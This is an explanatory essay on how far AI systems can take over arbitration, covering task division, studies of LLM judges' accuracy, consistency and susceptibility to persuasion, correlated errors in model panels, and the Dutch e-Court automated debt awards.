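# How much a human decides in AI-assisted arbitration, from automated awards to AI-set ranges

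## What an arbitrator decides, and where a machine can take part

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of a private arbitrator, usually a lawyer or someone with long experience of the trade. Courts will normally enforce the arbitrator's final decision, called the award. Businesses choose arbitration because it is private and tends to be quicker than a lawsuit, and it is common in construction, shipping and international trade. AI systems can now read the documents in a case and write a reasoned decision, so the people who run and use arbitration have to decide how much of the arbitrator's job to give them. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations in the United States, already runs a system that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and sign.

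An arbitrator has only the authority the parties give, usually in a clause of a contract they signed long before the dispute arose. In the United States, the main statute is the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now part of the United States Code's *Title 9—Arbitration*. It makes a written arbitration clause in a commercial contract as binding as any other contract term, with an exception since 2022 for disputes over sexual assault and harassment. If one party sues despite the clause, the court must put the trial on hold at the other's request. If one party refuses to arbitrate, a court can order it to.

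In a hypothetical dispute, a flooring subcontractor finishes work on a small office building and says the general contractor still owes it $24,000. The contractor refuses to pay and counterclaims $9,000 for defects it says it had to fix. If both claims succeed in full, the contractor owes a net $15,000. Depending on how the arbitrator weighs the evidence, the award could fall anywhere between $24,000 to the subcontractor and $9,000 to the contractor.

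The winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award, and the court must do so unless it finds one of a few defects listed in the statute. Confirmation gives the award the same force as any other court judgment. The loser has three months to ask the court to set aside ("vacate") the award on narrow grounds: corruption or fraud, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator who exceeded the powers the parties gave. Errors of fact or law are not on the list. In 2013, the US Supreme Court considered whether an arbitrator had exceeded his powers by deciding that a contract permitted class arbitration. According to *Supreme Court Decides Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court asked only whether the arbitrator had "even arguably" interpreted the contract, in which case his interpretation stands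 however bad it is.

The flooring dispute shows how few of an arbitrator's mistakes a court can correct. If the arbitrator accepts both claims in full but subtracts wrongly and writes $16,000, a court may correct the award, because the United States Code allows it to fix an evident miscalculation. If the arbitrator instead misreads the subcontract and rejects the counterclaim, the contractor owes $24,000, and the misreading is not a ground for undoing the award. An appeal might catch that mistake in a lawsuit, but the first decision in arbitration is usually final, so the person or machine making it needs to be good at it.

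Many small cases never reach a hearing. In documents-only arbitration, the arbitrator decides on written submissions and exhibits, without live witnesses. Farrell (2024), a construction lawyer, describes the AAA's construction rules of March 2024, which include a fast-track procedure for two-party cases with claims of up to $150,000. Where no claim exceeds $25,000, the arbitrator works from documents alone unless a party asks for a hearing or the arbitrator thinks one is necessary. Both claims in the flooring dispute fall under that limit. The contractor would have seven days to answer, and the award would be due 14 days after the final submissions.

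Skipping the hearing saves most of the money, but the arbitrator still charges a fee. The *Expedited Fast Track Roadmap* from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, gives the AAA's 2024 flat arbitrator fee for expedited commercial cases as $1,350, or $1,450 in California and New York. A $1,350 fee is under 6 percent of $24,000 but would be about two-thirds of a $2,000 claim, so the cost argument for removing the human is strongest for the smallest claims.

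Documents-only cases suit a machine because they have no witnesses or oral argument, so it can work from the same file as a human arbitrator would. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* (July 2026), the association's own system accepts simple two-party construction cases on documents and excludes those that are complex, involve several parties or large sums, or need testimony. Even a short file can still raise a hard question. If the subcontractor and the contractor give opposite written accounts of a phone call, a human arbitrator can hold a call with both of them. A procedure without a human needs another way to resolve the conflict, even if it is only a rule about which party loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

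### The tasks inside one decision

Deciding a case involves at least seven jobs. The first is organising the record, which means putting the subcontract, invoices, photographs and emails in order and working out which points the parties really dispute. The second is finding the facts, such as whether the floor lifted because the subcontractor used too little adhesive or because the contractor let the slab get wet. The third is applying the law, for example to determine whether the subcontract let the contractor withhold payment without written notice of the defects. The arbitrator then decides liability (whether either side owes the other anything) and quantum (how much). For example, the contractor might prove the defects, but the arbitrator might find only $6,000 of its $9,000 repair bill reasonable. Finally, the arbitrator writes the reasons and signs the document, which makes it an award.

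A machine can set a range for quantum, the amount owed, but not for liability, which is a yes-or-no question. If a system requires the arbitrator to award a subcontractor between $12,000 and $17,000, it has already determined that the contractor must pay. A system that sets ranges therefore either decides liability implicitly or can be used only after a human has decided it.

The early jobs, such as sorting and summarising, affect every later one, though they look clerical and institutions are relaxed about giving them to software. They seem safely permitted under the AAA's guidelines, which Evans quotes in *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026) and under which AI "shall not replace the arbitrator's analysis of the facts, law, and evidence". But if a machine's summary leaves out the one email in which the contractor approved the floor, neither the findings of fact nor the quantum will reflect it, and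 an arbitrator who reads only the summary has no way of noticing the omission.

### Five ways to divide the tasks

A machine can decide a case alone. The two companies upload their documents, the system does every job on the list, and the contractor learns that it must pay $15,000. This award is an automated decision because it takes effect without any person having considered the case.

A machine can also decide most cases and leave the rest to people. A case reaches a person by referral, when the system's confidence is low or the stakes are high, or by appeal, when a party unhappy with the decision asks for human review. Referral based on low confidence will miss wrong decisions made with high confidence. An appeal can catch these errors if the losing party notices them and thinks an appeal is worth the effort.

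In draft and review, the machine writes a proposed award with reasons, and a human arbitrator edits, signs and issues it. The AAA's system works this way.

A fourth possibility is that the machine computes a lowest and a highest award and the human chooses an amount within that range. The range can be binding, or it can be presumptive, which means the human may depart from it only by giving reasons. Parties can already limit an arbitrator by agreement. The *Expedited Construction Arbitration Rules* of JAMS, another American arbitration provider, include a "bracketed (or high-low)" option, in which the parties agree on a floor and a ceiling. Here, a machine would calculate those limits for each case.

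Finally, the machine can give the arbitrator an analysis, a single figure or a range as advice, which the arbitrator is free to ignore.

Writers usually place these possibilities on a spectrum. Evans describes three points on it: human arbitrators who use AI tools, hybrid systems in which AI drafts and a human issues the award, and pure AI arbitration, whose awards he thinks American courts cannot confirm under the present statute. Heep, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *A Human in the Loop*, sort the uses of AI into small, medium and large. Their medium example, software that helps choose the arbitrator, decides nothing about who owes what. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, list other classifications, based on the extent of human involvement, the stage of the process, the legal function and the stakes.

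A scale from "all human" to "all machine" is useful for distinguishing a research tool from an automated judge. But a binding range has no obvious place on it, because the scale measures two things at once.

### Work and power

One is the human's work, meaning how much of the file the person reads and how many of the seven jobs they do. The other is the human's power, meaning which awards the person can bring about. The table compares the two for the flooring dispute, assuming a machine has set a range of $12,000 to $17,000 in the subcontractor's favour.

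| Arrangement | What the human reads | Awards the human can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides alone | Nothing | None |
| Machine decides, human takes referred or appealed cases | Nothing in most cases, the whole file in the rest | None in most cases, any in the rest |
| Machine drafts, human signs | Anything from the draft alone to the whole file | Any |
| Machine sets a binding range, human chooses within it | Up to the whole file | $12,000 to $17,000 |
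| Machine advises | The whole file and the advice | Any |

An arbitrator who reviews a machine-written draft has more freedom to set the award than one who works inside the binding range, even if the reviewer spends only half an hour on the draft and the other reads every email and studies every photograph. The reviewer can reject the draft and award $24,000, or award the contractor $9,000. The other arbitrator can do neither, because the range covers only $5,000 of the $33,000 span of possible awards, or about 15 percent.

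Engineers faced a version of this problem long before arbitrators did. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation, running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the list and criticizes it for making every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He argues that a good design can have plenty of both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. He therefore proposes separate scales for automation and human control.

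The old list also treats narrowing the options to a few (level three) as a milder intrusion than carrying out the computer's own suggestion once a human approves (level five). This ranking is reasonable if the human can still pick something outside the shortlist. If the shortlist is binding, narrowing is the greater intrusion, at least for an arbitrator who could otherwise rewrite a draft as well as reject it.

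*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) comes closer to what arbitration needs. Its eight ways of describing a task shared by people and AI separate the checking that the work requires from the right to decide. It divides the right to decide into 20 types, ten with a human in charge and ten with an AI in charge. In each set, the other party's role shrinks from offering options, through approving or vetoing, to only observing, and finally to nothing. Four of the five arrangements fit somewhere on that scale. The binding range fits badly because the scale gives the decision to one side, while under a binding range the machine decides what is out of bounds and the human decides the rest.

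A reviewer who has the power to change a draft but signs every one unread has less influence on the result than an arbitrator who examines the file critically and moves the figure from $13,000 to $16,000. Only evidence of how reviewers behave can show whether they sign drafts unread. The difference in formal power still matters, because it determines what a careful reviewer could do when the machine is badly wrong.

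### Reliability and accountability

Two standards apply to every arrangement. The first is reliability, which means accuracy, consistency and freedom from systematic bias. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose the right award in the flooring dispute is $15,000. A system that gives $12,000 on every run is consistent but biased towards contractors. If it instead gave $12,000 on half its runs and $18,000 on the other half, it would have no systematic bias, but two subcontractors with identical cases could receive awards $6,000 apart. Either way, every award is wrong by $3,000. Human arbitrators have the same faults, so a system should be compared with them rather than with perfection. But a system's bias affects every case it handles, which may be many more than one arbitrator hears.

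Accuracy is the hardest part to assess because it presupposes a right answer, and arbitration seldom makes one public. Heep and colleagues point out that awards in international commercial arbitration are often unpublished, heavily redacted or without reasons. In the studies that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review, those who prefer algorithms in legal matters cite accuracy, consistency and impartiality, while people value human deciders for empathy and the chance to be heard. A documents-only procedure loses much of that human advantage, even when a human decides.

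Accountability means that an identifiable person can explain the result, correct it and answer for it. Heep and colleagues similarly ask for a human "capable of explaining, revising, and ultimately owning the decision". A signature meets only part of this requirement. A reviewer who signs a draft after a glance has the power to correct it, but without having gone through the file can only repeat the machine's reasons. An arbitrator inside a binding range may have studied the whole file and can explain why the subcontractor should get $16,000 and not $13,000, but has no power to go outside the range. If the subcontractor asks why $24,000 was never possible, the answer has to come from whoever built or chose the system that set the range.

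## How accurate and consistent AI decisions on legal disputes are

Few disputes have a known right answer, so researchers usually compare an AI system's decisions with a human's in the same cases. This can reward a system for copying human mistakes. If an arbitrator gets 90 percent of cases right, a perfect system would agree with her in only 90 percent of them, while a system that copied all her decisions, including the mistakes, would agree every time and score higher.

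Experienced decision-makers also disagree about the same file. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned 500 split decisions by panels of US federal appeal judges into short questions about which party should win, and put them to three large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the side that had won in court 54 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 53 percent and Google's Gemini 1.5 46 percent. A federal judge had sided with the losing party in every case, so scores close to chance don't necessarily mean the models answered badly. Asking lawyers for the right answers doesn't solve the problem of measuring accuracy, because someone would then have to check the lawyers' answers (*Caveat Lector*, 2024).

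Researchers have worked around this by designing cases in which the law dictates the answer, by having examiners mark a machine's written decisions, or by measuring only consistency. Almost all of their tests ask which side wins, so the results apply much more to liability than to the amount awarded.

### Cases with a designed answer

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal modelled on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes, and the appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, and the others received one that did not, which supported the conviction. The researchers also varied the defendant's character, which had no bearing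 on the legal question. He was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the case 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. The trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model to take in, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges mostly reversed it. Overall, the defendant's character influenced the judges and the precedent had no measurable effect on them, while GPT-4o and the students showed the opposite pattern.

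GPT-4o did not always follow precedent. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported that result, but also in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent pointed the other way. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards upholding lower courts, since most real appeals fail. They then repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of those the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

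The second experiment in Posner and Saran (2026), *Silicon Formalism*, is closer to an ordinary money dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that sum at $250,000 and Nebraska law would not. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. In half the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to mean the state where the woman and her friend both lived.

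Of the 61 federal judges who decided the case, 52 percent reached the answer the case was designed to have. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached it in all 200 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, GPT-4o 90 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini 79 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75 percent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

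A perfect score on 200 runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs covered eight versions of one case. The file also contained settled findings of fact and the full text of every legal source, and the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. The experiment does show that GPT-5 can apply a stated rule to agreed facts without being swayed by which party deserves sympathy. In the flooring dispute, that skill would help determine whether the subcontract let the contractor withhold payment without written notice, but not why the floor lifted.

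It is unclear whether the model judged better than the humans. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31 percent of cases, although the designed answer called for it in 46 percent, and they avoided it more often under South Dakota's looser standard than under Wyoming's rule. Some may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota law requires the answer Klerman and Spamann assigned to it. If that law leaves room for judgment, some of the supposed errors were legitimate decisions, and the gap between 100 and 52 percent overstates the model's advantage.

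Posner and Saran also argue from the war crimes case that, because GPT-4o decided like the law students, anyone who thinks it judged better than the professionals must also think that students make better judges than professionals. That doesn't seem to follow. Experience could make someone a better judge overall and still leave them too ready to uphold a conviction because the defendant is unpleasant.

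Legal realists argue more broadly that judges who bend a rule to avoid a bad result keep the law workable and acceptable to the public. Part of this argument is weaker in arbitration, because an award binds only the parties and develops no public law, but the concern about fairness still applies. If the contractor sent its notice of defects one day late, a strict machine might reject the counterclaim where a human arbitrator would excuse the delay. Businesses could reasonably want either kind of decision-maker, but they would need to know which one they were agreeing to.

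### Finding the law and writing reasons

An arbitrator usually has to find the relevant law, apply it and explain the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested these skills by giving three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which took over ruling on public procurement disputes from arbitration panels. The exam has a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge and a written judgment on a set of facts. The models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, while human candidates relied on memory. The official examiners and GPT-4o separately marked the judgments against the same criteria.

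| Model | Knowledge test (%) | Written judgment, marked by examiners (pass: 50) | Written judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (Polish) | 70 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's knowledge score is low partly because rate limits left time for only 30 of the 50 questions, of which it got 20 right. The written results are more serious, because all three models received zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that do not exist or do not apply, and GPT-4.1 spent part of its judgment on a legal issue that was not in the case. The examiners said GPT-4.1's text looked like a genuine ruling until they read it carefully.

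GPT-4o's marks are a reason not to use one model to check another. It gave all three judgments comfortable passes, with only five points between the best and the worst, compared with 29 in the examiners' marks.

The same models were very good at clerical work. On 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 percent accuracy on yes-or-no details such as whether a representative had filed the appeal.

The Polish exam was a small test, with one written case and three models that are now old. It probably understates what current systems can do, since GPT-4.1 was also one of the two worst performers in the car accident experiment, where GPT-5 made no mistakes. But the car accident file included all the relevant law, so that experiment did not test the task on which the models in the Polish exam scored zero.

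AI models have been known for years to invent legal authorities. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) showed that they did so even on the most cautious settings, and Posner and Saran cite that study's rates as between 58 and 88 percent of legal queries. Searching real sources reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Karp and colleagues cite a study of commercial legal research tools that found rates of 17 to 33 percent. In the car accident experiment, Posner and Saran found no invented authorities in GPT-5's opinions. A system for documents-only arbitration could partly guard against invented authorities by citing only the file and a fixed set of legal sources. A simple program can then check that a cited clause exists, but checking that the clause supports the argument is much harder.

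### The same disputes under a new version

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints about withdrawals, transfers and card charges to Kleros, an online service where randomly selected community members decide disputes. Ast, George and Dean and the Kleros research team gave 99 of these disputes to AI models, with the same decision rules the human jurors had used (*The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Wolters Kluwer, 2026). ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, so the two must have disagreed in at least 11. Claude's total was closer to the human jurors'.

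They then ran the same 99 disputes through Claude Opus 4.8, the next version of the same model. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Opus 4.8: customer wins | Opus 4.8: Lemon wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: customer wins | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7: Lemon wins | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed in 88 cases, or 89 percent. Lemon nearly always wins, so two systems would often agree even if neither used the evidence. A program that found for Lemon in every case would agree with Opus 4.8 in 94 cases, six more than Opus 4.7 did.

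Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It starts from the agreement two systems would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of decisions but assigned them to cases at random. Both would find for Lemon in 85/99 × 94/99 of cases, or 81.52 percent, and both would find for the customer in 14/99 × 5/99, or 0.71 percent. Chance agreement is therefore about 82.2 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the systems actually achieved:

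κ = (0.8889 − 0.8224) / (1 − 0.8224) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.37 is weak for two versions of one product given identical files. Kappa tends to be low when one result is rare, and 99 cases give only a rough estimate, but the raw counts also show weak agreement. At least one version found for the customer in 15 cases, and both did in only 4.

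Ten of the changes favoured Lemon and one favoured the customer. If the two versions differed only by random variation, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time. Ast and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that Opus 4.8 was stricter about requiring customers to prove their claims. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the charge. Opus 4.7 found for the customer, but Opus 4.8 held that the customer had not proved fraud, even though it accepted that Lemon's defence was weak.

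Nobody knows which version was right, because the test had no answer key. Opus 4.8 may have applied the burden of proof more correctly. But an update that neither party chose can change who wins. In the flooring dispute, the decision on the conflicting accounts of the phone call could depend on how strictly the current version treats the party with the burden of proof. Differences between versions also give a company a reason to write a favourable model into its contracts.

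Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Their main recommendation is to use panels of models, which resemble the panels of jurors that Kleros already offers. Their ties to Kleros are a reason to be careful with the recommendation, but matter less for the counts, which anyone can check against the published data. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the specific leanings found in the test may already be out of date.

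### Asking again, and asking differently

The same version of a model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of their 500 questions 20 times in identical words, with the models' "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. Setting the temperature to zero should make answers repeatable, but small differences in the order of calculations, or between the servers that run the model, may be enough to change the answer in a close case. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

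An AI's decisions in individual cases can change even when its average behavior is stable. Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with settings that were supposed to reproduce the original runs. GPT-4o's overall response to precedent and sympathy stayed about the same, but the outcome changed in 24 of the 100 runs. A party who lost on the first run and would have won on the second has good reason to object, even if the stable averages might satisfy a researcher.

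Models answer easier questions much more consistently. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models performed simpler judging tasks five times, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5 percent. GPT-5 gave the designed answer every time in the car accident case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately used a hard sample, split appeals, so most small contract claims should produce less variation than they found, though close ones may not.

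Rewording a model's instructions can also change its decisions. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, each with two sets of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, even after accounting for how often each model disagreed with itself on identical wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, with 20 trials per prompt. These models graded other AI systems' answers rather than deciding legal disputes, but an automated arbitrator also works from written instructions.

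An arbitration provider would probably use the same instructions in every case, so running each case several times would not show how their wording affects the decisions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that repeated calls and reworded prompts test different kinds of stability, and that a model can become more stable in one way and less stable in the other. A provider therefore needs to test several versions of its instructions before it launches a system, and again whenever the underlying model changes.

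None of these tests can detect an error that a model makes every time, such as GPT-4.1's in the Wyoming cases. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on questions about contracts, recommends counting the questions a model always answers correctly separately from those on which it repeats the same mistake.

### Submissions written to persuade

The parties control much of what a decision-maker reads and write it to win. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of the advocacy matters. They had four AI models of differing skill write arguments for each side of 15 split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty models or model set-ups then acted as judge. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half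 the time if only the merits counted.

Stronger advocates won more often before each of the 20 judges. Averaged over all pairings, they won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63 and over 90 percent of the time.

Some of this effect is appropriate in a hearing, because a better advocate may raise a point the other missed, and a good judge is open to changing their mind. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that real lawyers had made in the case. Those advocates won more often in all eight comparisons, but by small margins, so legal substance explains some of the advantage but probably not all of it. The study had no human judges for comparison, and good lawyers presumably sway them too. But a party who knows which model will decide can test drafts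 on it in private, which isn't possible with a human arbitrator.

An AI judge can also be hard to persuade because it is bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones. This seems to have been true of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small, cheap model that was the judge least affected by the advocates' skill. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which it read the two sides, its decision changed in 58 percent of trials.

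For the larger commercial models, swapping the order changed the winner in 11 to 18 percent of trials. Part of that could be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning allowance gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time when it saw no arguments, so two runs on the same question would disagree 8 to 15 percent of the time. Swapping the order changed its decision in 11 percent of trials, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, so repetition alone would produce disagreement in at most 6 percent of pairs. Its decisions changed in 18 percent, which suggests that the order mattered. An arbitration system could run every case in both orders and treat a changed result as a sign that the case is close.

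### What a panel of models can average out

Ast and colleagues propose replacing the single model with a tribunal of several, or even dozens, since models cost far less than human arbitrators. The idea rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added. A majority of three independent models, each right 80 percent of the time, would be right about 90 percent of the time.

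A panel that decides by majority over several AI runs reduces random variation. If a model finds for the subcontractor in 70 percent of runs, a majority of nine runs will find for the subcontractor about 90 percent of the time. This makes the award more predictable, but no more likely to be correct if the model's usual answer is wrong. Using different models also reduces instability, because they tend to be unstable on different questions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, all three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions.

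But models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was really worth, with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

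Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models would barely help, because at that correlation any number of them would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

The panel of nine models was right 72 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model, at 71.8 percent. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently of one another, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, so a unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it looks. On a second set of questions, the panel was right 77.7 percent of the time, while its best member was right 84.2 percent of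 the time.

Legal disputes could differ from those language puzzles, but the same pattern appears elsewhere. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing only the best models for a panel may make it less diverse. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions, the three models tested agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time, but none agreed with the courts more than 54 percent of the time.

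By the Lemon counts, a panel of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude would have found for the customer in four to seven of the 99 cases, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. The other two models would have outvoted Opus 4.7, the model most favourable to customers, which would be an improvement only if Opus 4.7 was wrong in those cases.

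## Fully automated decisions on small and numerous claims

Fully automating a small arbitration saves its main cost, which is paying someone to read the file. Companies have mostly tried this on small, similar claims. *e-Court* (Netjes and Lodder, 2019) describes a private Dutch arbitration service that handled 20,000 consumer debt claims in 2017, most without a human looking at the individual case. The makers of Arbitrus, a newer American system, want it to decide contested contract disputes as well.

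### From filing to payment

To start an automated case, the flooring subcontractor fills in a form with the parties' names, the $24,000 it claims and the reason for the claim, then uploads the subcontract, invoices and photographs. Forms make cases easy to compare, but they leave out anything their designers didn't think to request. If this form has a field only for signed change orders and the contractor approved extra work by text message, the approval may never enter the file.

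The system also has to establish that both sides agreed to arbitrate. At e-Court, a human arbitrator checked a company's standard terms, and the computer then processed the claims made under them. This avoids repeated work, but a mistake in that one check affects every claim that follows.

The other side then has to hear about the case. The rules of Fortuna Arbitration (2025), the company that runs Arbitrus, allow notice by email and give the respondent seven days to answer. An email to a bookkeeper who left the contractor last year could start the seven-day period. The system records that the email was sent but cannot detect whether anyone read it.

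A program can check some of the evidence, for example by confirming that the invoices add up to $24,000 and match the prices in the subcontract. e-Court's software also flagged claims that were unusually old or large, and runs of very small claims that suggested improper fees. Such flags miss false claims that look ordinary, and comparing documents won't reveal how wet the slab was if neither side recorded it. Arbitrus can put written questions to both parties, and one of its founders said in LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) that it accepts video of witnesses under cross-examination.

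The decision can come from fixed rules or from a language model. A fixed rule might award any overdue invoice unless the contractor gave written notice of defects within ten days. It produces the same result every time, and a lawyer can read it in advance. But whoever writes it must decide beforehand whether an email saying that the floor is coming up and asking for a call counts as notice. A language model can interpret the email, though less predictably. e-Court relied on simple rules and templates, while Arbitrus combines statistical models with language models.

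Reasons let the losing party check the decision. A rule-based system can list the rules it applied, and that list fully explains the result. A language model's reasons are written separately and may not reflect what produced the decision. Under Fortuna's rules, Arbitrus need not give reasons unless the parties ask for them in advance or the arbitrator considers them appropriate. A contractor who sees only an award of $24,000 can't tell whether the system rejected the counterclaim or overlooked it.

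Finally, the decision has to be enforced. An online marketplace that handles its users' payments can do this itself by refunding the buyer. Above the Law's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* reports that eBay has used an AI bot for disputes between buyers and sellers for some time. An arbitration company can't take money from the contractor's bank account, so a subcontractor with an unpaid award needs a court, and Evans argues that American courts cannot enforce an award made without a human. Dutch courts, however, enforced e-Court's awards for years, after a summary review that was unlikely to reveal a wrong one.

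### When the respondent never answers

The worst failure happens when the contractor misses the email. The file then contains only a signed subcontract, unpaid invoices and photographs of a finished floor. The right award on that evidence is $24,000, but if the contractor would have proved its $9,000 counterclaim, the right award on the full facts is $15,000. A better model doesn't fix this, because the mistake comes from the missing documents. A human arbitrator with the same file would probably make it too, unless she became suspicious and called the contractor.

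Arbitration rules usually try to limit this harm. Under FAI (2024), the Finland Arbitration Institute's expedited rules, the arbitrator may continue without the respondent but may not treat silence alone as an admission. Fortuna's rules forbid an award based solely on a default and require the party who appears to submit evidence. These rules stop a subcontractor with no evidence from winning by default. They don't stop one whose evidence is genuine but incomplete. An automated system could go further by asking the subcontractor whether the contractor ever complained about the work, and reopening the award if the answer proves false.

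Customers facing a claim at e-Court normally did not respond. The creditor, usually a health insurer, sent the customer a letter announcing arbitration, and the customer had a month to choose a state court instead. The customer then had from Monday morning to Friday afternoon to upload a defence. If none arrived, the system awarded the claim unless the claim seemed clearly unlawful or unfounded. If the customer did respond, a second week of argument followed and a human arbitrator decided.

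Only 12 percent of defendants responded. At that rate, about 17,600 of the 20,000 claims in 2017 would have gone undefended. *The robot judge of e-Court* (de Ruiter, 2018) reports that the insurers' claims almost always succeeded. Most of those awards may well have been right, since people who stop paying their premiums usually owe the money. But among thousands of people who didn't respond, it is hard to find the customer who had already paid or whom the insurer had confused with someone else.

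Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so e-Court issued its automated awards in the name of a human arbitrator who made only random checks. In written questions recorded in the Dutch lower house's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), two members of parliament cited an e-Court arbitrator as saying that he did not check the documents, never spoke to the parties and signed the awards unseen.

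Netjes and Lodder defend e-Court by comparing it with the Dutch district courts. Those courts also give undefended debt claims only a marginal check, and they sampled a few claims while e-Court's software screened every one. The comparison is fair and makes e-Court look less unusual than the phrase "robot judge" suggests. Their evidence that e-Court was more accurate is weaker. They report that no one had ever proved one of its calculations wrong, but their source is an article co-written by e-Court's founder. Nearly nine in ten defendants never responded, so hardly anyone was in a position to find an error, and a correct calculation doesn't show that the customer owed the debt.

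### Why e-Court stopped

By January 2018, 94 percent of Dutch health insurers had put e-Court in their standard terms, and e-Court expected more than 40,000 cases that year. That month, debt advisers published a critical report, and hostile press coverage followed. The chairman of the Council for the Judiciary called e-Court an opaque black box. Courts stopped giving permission to enforce its awards until the Supreme Court had ruled on them, which forced e-Court to suspend its service.

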